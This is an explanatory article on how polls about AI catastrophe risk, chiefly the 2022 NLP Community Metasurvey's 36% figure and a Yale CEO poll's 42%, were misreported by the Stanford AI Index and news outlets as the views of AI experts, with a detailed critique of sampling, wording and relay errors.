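# Polls of CEOs, NLP researchers, forecasters and the public reported as what AI experts believe

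## What a poll needs before it can speak for AI researchers

People writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite two poll figures, 36% and 42%. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported that 36% of surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, agreed in 2022 that an AI catastrophe was plausible. The 42% are about 50 of the 119 chief executives who answered a poll at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, according to CNN's Matt Egan in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*.

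Nobody can yet observe whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so readers and lawmakers give weight to the opinions of people who know the field. Someone who sees either figure second-hand, in a headline or a report, may easily mistake it for the opinion of AI researchers in general. Reporting a poll result as the view of a group other than the one that answered is a misattribution. Spotting one and judging how much damage it does requires some knowledge of survey methods.

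### Whom a poll can describe

Every survey has a target population, the group it sets out to describe. For a national poll this is usually the adults living in the country, and census tables show how many there are and how they divide by age, sex and schooling. There is no census of AI experts, so when the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, wanted to compare expert and public opinion in 2024, its staff had to build a list by hand. According to the methodology of *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, they listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then removed people living outside the United States, which left 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933 of these people and wrote to all of them, and the final sample was 1,013 experts.

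That is about 13% of the people they wrote to. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer, though some researchers divide by the whole target population instead, which can change the rate a lot. The response rate for the public half of the same study can correctly be given as 91%, counting only the panel members Pew invited, or as 3%, also counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it.

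A low response rate does not by itself make a survey inaccurate. The National Academies explain that the error from missing answers depends on what share of people did not respond and how much they differ from those who did. For a simple percentage, the two multiply. Suppose 10% of a field answers a survey and 40% of them say yes. If 38% of the non-respondents would also have said yes, the survey is off by 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 points. If only 15% of them would have, the survey is off by 0.9 × 25, or 22.5 points, with the same response rate, and the true figure is 17.5%. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, accordingly tells readers to treat all response rates with scepticism. Its *Response Rates* (2022) notes that some of the least biased results have come from surveys with unimpressive response rates.

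Nobody knows what AI researchers who don't answer surveys think, so even the direction of the error is unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel, because the same person can expect a great deal from AI and fear it for that reason.

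How the pollster finds respondents matters at least as much as how many reply. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew, for example, recruits its public panel from a random draw of home addresses. All other samples are nonprobability samples, and AAPOR (2022) includes those recruited through social media or personal networks. Michael and colleagues found many of their NLP researchers through these channels. Fortune (2023) noted that the chief executives were guests at an invitation-only summit.

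*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of how much a poll's result can depend on who chooses to take part. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them filled in a survey both before and after. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares list self-selection first among the reasons for the gap. They also note that their question told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, that it offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank box, and that more than two years of rapid progress lay between the surveys. One detail supports self-selection. People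 who had read little about the subject arrived with much the same estimates as people who had read a lot, and both groups had chosen to spend an evening on that book.

This is also why a margin of error doesn't help with such polls. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) describes the margin as the range in which the result would probably have fallen had the pollster talked to everybody in the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* says yes, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 42% of 119 chief executives, the formula gives plus or minus 9 points, but that figure is meaningful only if the 119 were chosen at random, and they came from a guest list. AAPOR restricts the measure to probability samples for this reason, and the pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded AAPOR's annual conference of the association's view that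 a margin of sampling error for a self-identified sample "is misleading". Since 2015, however, pollsters have been allowed to publish a measure of precision for a nonprobability sample if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR 2016).

Pew says the answers to its expert survey represent only the people who gave them, yet it reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 points, which is what the formula gives for a random sample of 1,013. The sample was not random, because Pew's staff wrote to every address they had. The main uncertainty is whether the 13% who replied resemble the 87% who did not, and a margin of error doesn't measure that. Even a valid margin of error applies only to the group sampled, so a perfect random sample of chief executives would not show what AI researchers believe.

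### Agreement and probability

Even when a poll reaches the right people, the meaning of its result depends on the question. Two kinds of question produce percentages that look the same in print. An agreement question gives the share of people who agree with a statement, while a probability question gives the mean or median of people's estimates of how likely an event is.

If ten researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, all ten may well agree that such a catastrophe is "plausible", since 1% is a long way from impossible and the stakes are high. The same beliefs would then produce 100% on the agreement question and 1% on the probability question.

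In a second group of ten, nine people think a catastrophe is impossible and one puts it at 90%. Agreement falls to 10%, but the mean probability rises to 9%, nine times that of the first group. So we can't convert an agreement share into a probability, or even use it to tell which of two groups thinks a catastrophe is more likely. The share is the proportion of people whose private estimate is high enough for them to call a catastrophe "plausible", and nobody knows how high that is for each person.

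The mean and median answers to a probability question can be far apart, so a writer can report a bigger or smaller number by choosing between them. The AI researchers whose median answer was 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of high answers raises the mean without changing the median.

Even when a poll offers degrees of plausibility, its results don't show what probability respondents have in mind. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers on whether an AI able to improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The Romanian site Playtech reported that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible (*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Nearly two thirds of the researchers therefore considered the danger plausible, but they could have had 2% or 60% in mind.

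A poll question that gives no date can also mislead. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats humans at most tasks. The question gave no time frame, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as a very different story from the familiar one of a field fixated on existential threats. This doesn't contradict a poll in which a third of researchers call a catastrophe plausible, because people can acknowledge a danger when a pollster names it and still worry more about something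 else.

### Four things that change on the way

Readers usually see a poll figure in reports, articles and posts that took it from another source. These can repeat the number accurately but misreport who answered the poll, who conducted it, what it asked, and how certain the answer was.

An invented example illustrates all four errors. At a medical congress held in a lecture hall rented from a university, a trade magazine asks 200 radiologists whether AI could make their job unnecessary within twenty years. Thirty percent say yes. The first writer to report this calls the radiologists "experts in medical AI", though most of them have only used the software. A second writer sees the university's name and credits it with the poll, which makes the poll look like academic research. A third reports a 30% chance that radiologists will lose their jobs, treating the share of people who said yes as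 a probability. The fourth error is to report that the radiologists said AI "will" replace them, when they said only that it "could".

Together, the four changes produce the headline "University study: medical AI experts see 30% chance that AI will replace radiologists". The 30% is right, so a fact-checker who compares only the number with the original will pass it. Strictly, the only misattribution is swapping the radiologists for AI experts, but that swap makes the other changes easier to believe, because a forecast sounds more natural coming from experts at a university than from people at a trade congress. No one in the chain need have been dishonest, since each writer altered a few words and may never have seen the poll question.

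### When is it a consensus?

"Consensus" is a stronger word than "many" or even "most", and survey researchers who use it carefully set a threshold for it. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 panellists rated, on five-point scales, who is vulnerable to each of 24 AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with it. The researchers called a rating a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it.

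They did not apply that rule to their most quotable result, that the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if business continues as usual. They also report that the panellists' estimates diverged sharply. "Experts put the chance above 10%" is a fair summary of the mean, but it would be wrong to say that experts agree the chance is that high.

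Figures of 36% and 42% fall far short of any such standard. In both polls, more of those who took a side took the opposite one. Michael and colleagues wrote of a "substantial minority", and Egan wrote that the chief executives' poll "found little consensus". A minority of 36%, or even 49%, can be alarming and a good reason to take a risk seriously, but it is not a consensus. A bare majority isn't one either. In the survey where 51% considered AGI inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

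Consensus on a probability question would mean that the estimates are close together, whatever their average, and often they aren't. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, so a median between those figures would not represent either group's view.

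### Who counts as an AI expert

No licence or register makes somebody an AI expert, and at least four groups go by the name.

Conference authors are the easiest experts to count because their publications are on record. Michael and colleagues defined their group narrowly, as people with at least two papers at the main NLP venues within three years. Pew Research Center drew much more widely, from 21 conferences that included both NeurIPS, one of the main research meetings in machine learning, and the AI in Finance Summit New York. In its *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, an interviewer asks Pew senior researcher Brian Kennedy whether the results represent all AI experts. He answers "No", since no definitive source exists on who the experts are.

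Staff at the AI laboratories know the newest systems best, but pollsters have no public list of them, and individuals tend to speak for the rest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He may well be right about his colleagues, but he cited no poll. The Los Angeles Times article that quotes him, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), also quotes an estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, but its opening summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", in the plural.

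Executives of AI companies count as experts in some settings. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's description calls its signatories a "historic coalition of experts". Running an AI company is different from running Walmart, but a phrase like "industry leaders" covers both.

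Policy specialists make up the fourth group. The heading of a Council on Foreign Relations article on AI's future cites a survey of "350 experts", and the opening paragraph identifies them as foreign policy experts. Saeri and colleagues accepted panellists with two years in a relevant job, which could include work at a policy think tank, so a panellist need never have trained a model. Neither choice is wrong, and policy specialists may be the better group to ask about governance. Pollsters can always say plainly whom their results describe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), for example, states that it sought the beliefs of national security practitioners, not those of researchers or the public.

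It is far from obvious which of these groups are experts on AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many people highly skilled in machine learning had encountered few of the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew the least about them were also the least concerned. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried choose to study them. A pollster who selects respondents by their publications will get many who have hardly thought about AI risk, while one who selects by knowledge of AI risk will get many who chose the subject because it frightened them.

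## The 2022 survey of NLP researchers and what its 36% measured

The 36% comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, mainly to find out how well NLP researchers know each other's opinions. They suspected that people in the field waste effort defending views almost everyone already holds, or build arguments on premises that most of their colleagues reject. So they asked respondents whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. They took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, which compare philosophers' views with what philosophers believe about each other's views.

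The survey used 32 statements that researchers argue about in public, on subjects such as the influence of private companies and the carbon footprint of large models. Four of them were about AGI and major risks, and the 36% comes from one of those four.

Respondents guessed what share of their colleagues agreed with a statement by picking one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the survey team averaged the midpoints. Some of the guesses were far from the actual share.

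| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| NLP research will have a good overall impact in future | 87% | 71% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
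| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

On catastrophe, respondents' average guess about their field's views was almost exactly right, though an average built from such wide ranges can be right even if few individual guesses are. Because the survey was designed to find where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views, this was one of its less notable results, but it became the famous one.

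### A scale with no middle

Respondents gave their own view by choosing "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option to make people consider which side they were on. Under the instructions, the weak answers covered views just barely on one side, such as "depends, leaning positive/negative". Anyone who still couldn't choose could say that they knew too little about the issue, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to answer.

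The 36% is the share of people taking a side who agreed or weakly agreed, so it includes some who were nearly undecided. The authors warn that their totals probably include "a lot of people who do not strongly hold the opinion."

The paper shows the split between weak and outright agreement within the 36% only as coloured bars, without numbers. It does give numbers for another statement, that NLP funding and jobs would fall by at least half within ten years. In total, 30% agreed with that statement, but only 7% chose plain "agree". If the catastrophe answers had split the same way, about 8% of those who took a side would have agreed outright. There is no particular reason to think they did, since people may hold firmer views on catastrophe than on research budgets. Still, a total like this can consist mostly of weak answers, and readers can't tell from the total alone.

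### Who answered

The survey's target population was people who had published at least two papers since 2019 in the main publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. A search of the ACL's online archive found 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 reported having the two papers, or about 5% of the target population. Every result in the paper, including the 36%, is based on those 327.

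Even Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, gives the 36% as a share of "480 researchers" in a passage that Bausch (2023) quotes on his weblog. That would be 173 people, far more than could have agreed.

The team emailed the society's members, handed out flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers. They did not draw a random sample. To encourage responses, the team promised $10 to a charity for each of the first 1,000 people to finish. *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, posted on LINGUIST List, also encouraged readers to pass the survey on through email lists, lab Slack groups and Twitter, so the team did not control all of the recruiting.

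Twitter was the most important channel for reaching respondents, with 37% hearing of the survey there and 21% through the society's email. About three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Michael and colleagues think this is probably a large source of bias, though they don't know how many NLP researchers use Twitter. They argue that the survey was partly about the field's public conversation, much of which took place on Twitter. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the whole field thinks about catastrophe.

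The respondents also lived disproportionately in the United States, which was home to 58% of them but only 35% of the society's members. The Asia-Pacific region was home to 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Only 3% of respondents, about ten people, lived in China. The survey team noticed the imbalance while the survey was still running and tried to fix it through WeChat and personal emails, with little success. The comparison is rough because the society's members are not quite the same group as recently published authors, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

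Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%, or about 70 people. Even without other flaws, the survey would therefore be weak evidence of the views of staff at the companies that build the largest models. Gender was the only trait that matched well, with women making up 25% of respondents and 24% of attendees at the society's 2017 conference.

Pollsters often correct for skews like these by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues decided against it because they had no reliable figures for their target population and because ten people were too few to represent Chinese NLP. Weighting those ten more heavily would mostly have magnified noise. This was probably the right decision, but it means the 36% is an unweighted share of the people who answered. Since 95% of the target population did not answer, every ten points of difference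 between respondents and nonrespondents would put the figure off by 9.5 points.

### What the statement said

In their paper, Michael and colleagues numbered this statement Q3-4 and gave it the short label "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Fortune (2023) quoted the words "nuclear-level catastrophe" as the researchers' warning. Respondents saw only the full statement, without the label. It called it "plausible" that AI or machine learning systems could make decisions leading to a catastrophe before 2100, and set the scale of that catastrophe as no smaller than "an all-out nuclear war".

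The label leaves out the most important word, "plausible". "What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" concedes that people could read the word as "possible" or as "likely", and that the difference is great when the subject is a global catastrophe. The wording is also hedged twice, since respondents judged whether it was plausible that something *could* happen.

The statement's phrase "decisions made by AI" covers any AI or machine learning system, even one that is neither superhuman nor particularly clever. Michael and colleagues invited comments, which show that respondents had quite different scenarios in mind. Some found the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would ever give it the "big red button". Others thought an AI that supplied one minor warning signal could make a mistake with catastrophic results if relations between the great powers were tense enough. People in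 this second group could agree with the statement without believing in AGI at all. But somebody who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might have disagreed, because in that case humans make the decision.

Some respondents rejected the phrase altogether. They said AI systems don't make decisions, because every apparent decision goes back to the people who chose the training data, designed the system, tested it or put it to use. A respondent with this objection who marked "disagree" lowered the percentage, but one who called the question ill-posed was left out of the calculation and didn't affect it. The paper doesn't report which answer these respondents gave.

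In 2022, "this century" covered the almost eighty years that remained until 2100. Respondents could agree whether they expected a catastrophe by 2030 or only after 2090, so the 36% is not evidence that researchers thought the danger was close.

The comparison with nuclear war sets a minimum size for the catastrophe but doesn't specify its kind. A pandemic or a collapse of the food supply would count if it were bad enough. The catastrophe need not involve nuclear weapons, although the comments about the red button suggest that some people read the statement as a question about them. The statement doesn't mention human extinction. Extinction would be "at least as bad", but so would many disasters that most of humanity survived, so the result doesn't show how many of those who agreed had extinction in mind. The paper also raises doubts about whether people can judge well against a yardstick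 so far outside their normal experience. Few NLP researchers can have a considered estimate of how bad an all-out nuclear war would be.

Several respondents complained that this yardstick was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% underestimates how many respondents are seriously concerned about the negative impacts of AI. That seems right, but such concern is much broader than what the statement described. The figure is too high as a measure of how many respondents thought a catastrophe on that scale was likely, because it also includes those who read "plausible" as "possible".

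Another reason not to put too much weight on the exact wording is that respondents may not have paid close attention to it. The survey was supposed to take about 20 minutes, which left less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 statements and 32 guesses about colleagues, even before any questions about the respondent's time in the field or employer. The paper reporting the results suggests that some people may have swapped a hard question for an easier one. Asked whether AI will change society more than the Industrial Revolution did, they may have answered whether it will make things very weird fairly soon. The paper also suggests treating the answers as something between a belief and a signal, since people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to.

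Every respondent saw the same version of each statement, so we don't know how much the answers depended on whether it was worded positively or negatively. Survey designers sometimes show half the sample a negated version, which here would have said that such a catastrophe is *not* plausible. Michael and colleagues considered this but decided it would complicate the analysis too much. They also point out that the people willing to attack an opinion aren't always the same as those who would defend its opposite. It would therefore be risky to report that 64% of respondents believed AI catastrophe to be implausible, when they had only declined to endorse one statement, some of them weakly.

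### How many people were the 36%?

The paper gives no head count for the statement. If all 327 respondents took a side, 36% of them is 118 people. Opt-outs stayed below 20% on every statement, so at least 262 people took a side on this one, and 36% of 262 is 94. About 94 to 118 people therefore agreed or weakly agreed, and about 168 to 209 disagreed or weakly disagreed.

Those who agreed therefore made up between 29% and 36% of all 327 respondents. The 36% figure is correct as a share of those who took a side, but it is correct as a share of all the NLP researchers surveyed only if nobody opted out.

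Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). The survey had 81 women and 85 minority respondents, so at most about 37 women and 45 minority respondents agreed. The two groups may well overlap, because respondents decided for themselves whether they counted as a minority. If people in every group opted out at the same rate, agreement was about 33% among respondents who weren't women and about 30% among those who didn't identify as a minority.

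Michael and colleagues report that both groups were significantly more likely to agree. They suggest that because new technology has already harmed these groups disproportionately, their members may have less faith that anyone will manage a dangerous technology well. The survey can't test this explanation. The correlation between minority status and agreement was also weak (0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and opinions differed far more within each group than between groups.

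### What else these respondents believed

Most of the 36% who agreed with the catastrophe statement still expected NLP research to have a good overall impact in future. Among all respondents who took a side on that question, 87% expected a good impact, and 32% of these optimists agreed with the catastrophe statement. Among those who didn't expect a good impact, 60% agreed, but this group was so small that optimists must have made up nearly four fifths of everyone who found a catastrophe plausible.

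Michael and colleagues put the overlap at 23% of respondents. This doesn't quite fit their other figures, because 32% of 87% is 28%. The most likely explanation is that the 23% is a share of everyone who filled in the survey, including people who declined to take a side on at least one of the two statements. If so, it represents about 75 people, and roughly one respondent in six declined to take a side on at least one statement.

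Some respondents expected NLP research to do good and also thought that AI could plausibly cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. "What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" offers two possible explanations: they may not have taken "plausibly" to mean "likely", or they may have thought the benefits large enough to outweigh the danger. The difference between the two survey statements may also explain it. The optimistic statement was about NLP research and the catastrophe statement was about AI in general, so a researcher who works on translation software could approve of their own field and still worry about military uses of image recognition.

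By comparison, 73% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly transform society, twice as many as agreed with the statement about catastrophe. Both statements used the word "plausibly", covered the same century and compared the outcome to a huge historical event. So respondents weren't simply agreeing with anything described as plausible, and the 36% is some evidence of their views on catastrophe in particular.

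The paper also uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find groups of answers that tended to go together. One group, labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", included the beliefs that AGI is an important issue, that recent work is a step towards it, and that AI could transform society. The catastrophe statement appeared in a different group, labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism", alongside the views that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and that attempts to explain how models work are on the wrong track. It was not among the five answers most closely tied to "Concern about Fast Progress".

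This suggests that some of those who agreed feared AI because they thought it worked badly, rather than because they expected it to become too powerful. The comment about a faulty warning signal fits this interpretation. The evidence is limited, because the pessimism group accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the data, and people who agreed with the catastrophe statement were also somewhat more likely to agree with the ones about AGI. Still, citing the 36% as support for a particular scenario involving superintelligent machines assumes something the respondents never said.

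The answers behind the 36% date from mid-2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, and are more than four years old as of October 2026. When Michael and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in 2023, they were already wondering how far opinions had moved, and mentioned the arrival of GPT-4 as one reason opinions might have changed. Their call for participation had described the project as "an initial study" and expressed hopes for future surveys.

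## How the AI Index and the press relayed the 36% figure

The survey team put its results online in August 2022, and journalists were reporting the 36% figure within weeks. In September, New Scientist wrote that a third of scientists working on AI said it could cause a global disaster, although the survey covered only NLP researchers. The Times said a third of scientists feared "judgment day from robots", which widened the group to all scientists and added robots that the survey statement didn't mention.

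That month, the science site IFLScience covered the survey in an article that was more careful than its headline, *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes* (Felton, 2022). The opening sentence referred to people "working in artificial intelligence", but the next gave the actual criterion, at least two publications in computational linguistics since 2019. Felton kept the word "plausible", noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and reported some respondents' complaint that "all-out nuclear war" set the bar too high. He gave readers most of what they needed to judge the figure, but did not mention that about 95% of the target population hadn't answered.

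The article's mistakes go beyond its headline. Felton presented the 36% as part of what researchers believe about AGI, a term that doesn't appear in the statement. Someone could agree with the statement while imagining something much more mundane, such as a faulty warning system. He also turned a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war into "humanity's destruction". Together, these two changes turn an answer about any AI system and any disaster on that scale into a belief that human-level machines could destroy humanity. Felton made a third mistake when he quoted the paper on people who expected NLP to do good and still found a catastrophe plausible. He swapped his bracketed explanations of two question numbers, which was harmless because the same people agreed with both statements.

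### The survey in the AI Index

Seven months later, the figure appeared again in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the sixth edition of a yearly collection of data about AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its editors promise "rigorously vetted" data for policymakers, executives, journalists and others, and they want it to be the most credible source on AI in the world. A reporter on a deadline has little reason to check where such a report got its figures.

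Stanford HAI didn't run the survey, and it credits "Michael et al., 2022" on every chart. The survey takes up six pages (334 to 339) of the AI Index's new chapter on public opinion, straight after results from a Pew poll of ordinary Americans. That is an odd place for a survey of specialists, but the heading on each page names the NLP research community, so the placement alone would not mislead readers.

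In the first paragraph, Stanford HAI called the survey "one of the most complete pictures of the attitudes AI researchers have" toward AI research, though it had referred to the NLP community only a few lines earlier. "Complete" is a fair description of the range of subjects, since the 32 statements run from carbon footprints to AGI. But it greatly overstates how much of the field answered, since the respondents were 5% of the recent authors in one subfield. The editors don't give that 5% anywhere in the six pages, or mention that Twitter brought in more respondents than any other channel. A footnote refers readers to the paper for the method.

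The editors wrote that 480 people completed the survey and that 68% of them had published at least two ACL papers, but left out that every result covers only the 327 people in that 68%. Since the charts in the Index show a "% of Respondents", a reader who wants to know how many people the 36% were will naturally take 36% of 480, which gives far too many. The omission doesn't change any of the percentages.

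The alarm over the 36% figure started outside the AI Index. Its editors wrote that a large majority of researchers thought AI could soon bring revolutionary change, while "only 36%" thought its decisions could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". They didn't mention the figure in the ten main takeaways at the front of the report. Michael and colleagues had described the same group as a "substantial minority", and Felton had called the 36% "non-trivial". The word "only" is defensible because 36% is small compared with the 73% who thought revolutionary change was plausible, but it is still an opinion about how much worry is a lot, since 36% can look very large when the worry is about something comparable to nuclear war.

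Other errors suggest that nobody at Stanford HAI checked these pages very closely. The editors wrote that a "plurality" saw recent progress as a step towards AGI, although the figure was 57%, which is a majority. They also wrote that the community "strongly feels" that private firms have too much influence, but the total they cited includes respondents who agreed only weakly.

### Labels that no respondent saw

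The six charts in the Index cover all 32 statements from the survey and identify each one by a short label from the paper. Respondents never saw these labels, which Michael and colleagues included for readers' convenience and printed next to the real wording. The Index omits the real wording, and in three places its text describes people as agreeing with "the statement that" followed by something very close to a label.

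Some of the labels are fair summaries. Others change the meaning quite a lot, as these four do.

| Label in the charts | What respondents read (shortened) | What the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe | It is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | Drops "plausible" and "this century" |
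| AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change | Automation of work by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Adds "soon" and drops "plausibly" |
| Scaling solves practically any important problem | Bigger versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | Drops the limit to NLP |
| LMs understand language | Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense | Turns a possible future model into the ones we have |

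The word "soon" is the clearest example of a label adding a claim that respondents had not made. Someone who expected the change in 2095 could still agree with the second statement. Stanford HAI copied "soon" from the label into its own sentence about what researchers feel, and the press picked it up from there.

Michael and colleagues bear some of the responsibility because they wrote the labels. "Nuclear-level catastrophe" is much easier to quote than the full statement, and researchers can expect busy readers to copy the short version.

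### Why the Index has 77% where the paper has 74%

Two numbers in the Index don't match the text of the paper it cites. According to Stanford HAI, 77% of respondents thought that private firms had too much influence and 86% expected industry to produce the most widely cited research. Michael and colleagues give 74% and 82% in the text of the 2022 preprint. The evidence points to a mistake in the paper's text rather than careless copying at Stanford.

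In the peer-reviewed version, Michael and colleagues print 77% and 86% in their chart of the results. That version came out three months after the Index, so the editors of the Index can't have copied it and most likely used the charts in the preprint. A small clue is that the Index uses the preprint's label for a statement about anonymous peer review, "Author anonymity is worth it", which the survey team later reworded.

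One claim in the preprint's text also matches the chart's figures but not the text's own. According to the text, respondents underestimated agreement with both statements by more than 15 points. Their average guesses were 61% for the influence of private firms and 64% for industry's citations. For the influence of private firms, the gap is 16 points if actual agreement was 77%, as in the chart, but only 13 if it was 74%, as in the text.

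A second check uses the breakdown by employer. Michael and colleagues report that 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence. Academics were 73% of the sample and industry was 22%, which gives a combined figure of about 76%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the few respondents who worked elsewhere and those who didn't take a side, but it is closer to 77% than to 74%. So the editors of the Index probably copied the right numbers. All 32 percentages in their charts also appear in the charts of the peer-reviewed paper.

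The mismatch helps show where a writer got the figures. Felton gives 74%, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, gives 74% and 82%, so both seem to have worked from the paper's text. The Decoder still got another result wrong, reporting that 73% considered AI's automation of text potentially problematic for society. The statement was about how much change the automation of labour could bring, and people who expected that change to be wonderful could also agree with it.

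### From the Index to the news

Fortune reported on the survey on 10 April 2023. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the claim to "a third of researchers" and to a new Stanford report. He quoted "nuclear-level catastrophe", "revolutionary societal change" and "important concern" as things that researchers had said or warned of. All three phrases come from the labels. None of them appeared in the survey, and no respondent said them.

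Bove mentioned NLP but defined it as "the branch of computer science concerned with developing A.I.," which describes AI research as a whole. Many people in AI work on image recognition or robots and have little to do with language. Readers could not tell from this definition that the survey covered only one subfield.

In his worst sentence, Bove wrote that many experts consider AI a watershed for human society, "But 36% don't mean that as a positive". The survey shows something close to the opposite, since most of the people who found a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP research to have a good overall impact. One paragraph later, he reported that an overwhelming majority of researchers expected a positive impact from "A.I. and natural language processing", although the survey statement covered only NLP. His two sentences are hard to reconcile unless the reader knows that the groups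 overlap.

He also referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford", although a team based mostly at New York University ran the survey. He then referred to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", which readers could take to mean that the respondents worked at Stanford.

Bove's article doesn't date the survey either. The researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed, and Stanford HAI gives the dates in its first sentence about the survey. Because Bove also discussed ChatGPT, the race between Google and Microsoft, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, a reader would naturally assume that the researchers gave their warning in response to these events. The article was still online in May 2026 without a correction, and Felton's has none.

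The Jerusalem Post also called it a survey from Stanford's institute. It asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe, then said the survey didn't exactly explain this but did show uses of AI in nuclear science. The NLP survey contains nothing about nuclear science. The Index does mention that AI had helped with hydrogen fusion research, and the newspaper seems to have treated the whole Index as one survey. The newspaper's question comes from misreading the label, in which "nuclear" refers to the size of the catastrophe, not its cause.

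Improve the News' *Survey* states in its heading that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. It then gives two opposing "narratives", the first of which argues for a pause in AI development even though "just 41%" of researchers believe AI should be regulated. The 41% had agreed that governments should regulate *NLP systems*. The difference matters because Michael and colleagues report that some respondents wanted to know whether the statement meant only rules specific to NLP or also more general ones. A researcher could oppose special rules for translation software and still want strict ones for AI in weapons.

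The most exaggerated version comes from Atlas VPN, a company that sells privacy software. IT-Online, a South African trade site, published a text credited to "data presented by Atlas VPN". It opens with the claim that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe that AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Atlas VPN got the data from Stanford, which got it from the survey team. The text also includes the months of the survey, the total of 480 people and a good definition of NLP, which was enough for the writer to see that the opening claim was wrong.

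| Relay | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Felton | "A Third Of AI Researchers" | NLP researchers became AI researchers |
| Stanford HAI | "only 36% feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" | "Plausible" and "this century" disappeared |
| Bove | "36% don't mean that as a positive" | People who found a catastrophe plausible became people who expect AI to do harm |
| The Jerusalem Post | "a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI" | Stanford replaced the survey team |
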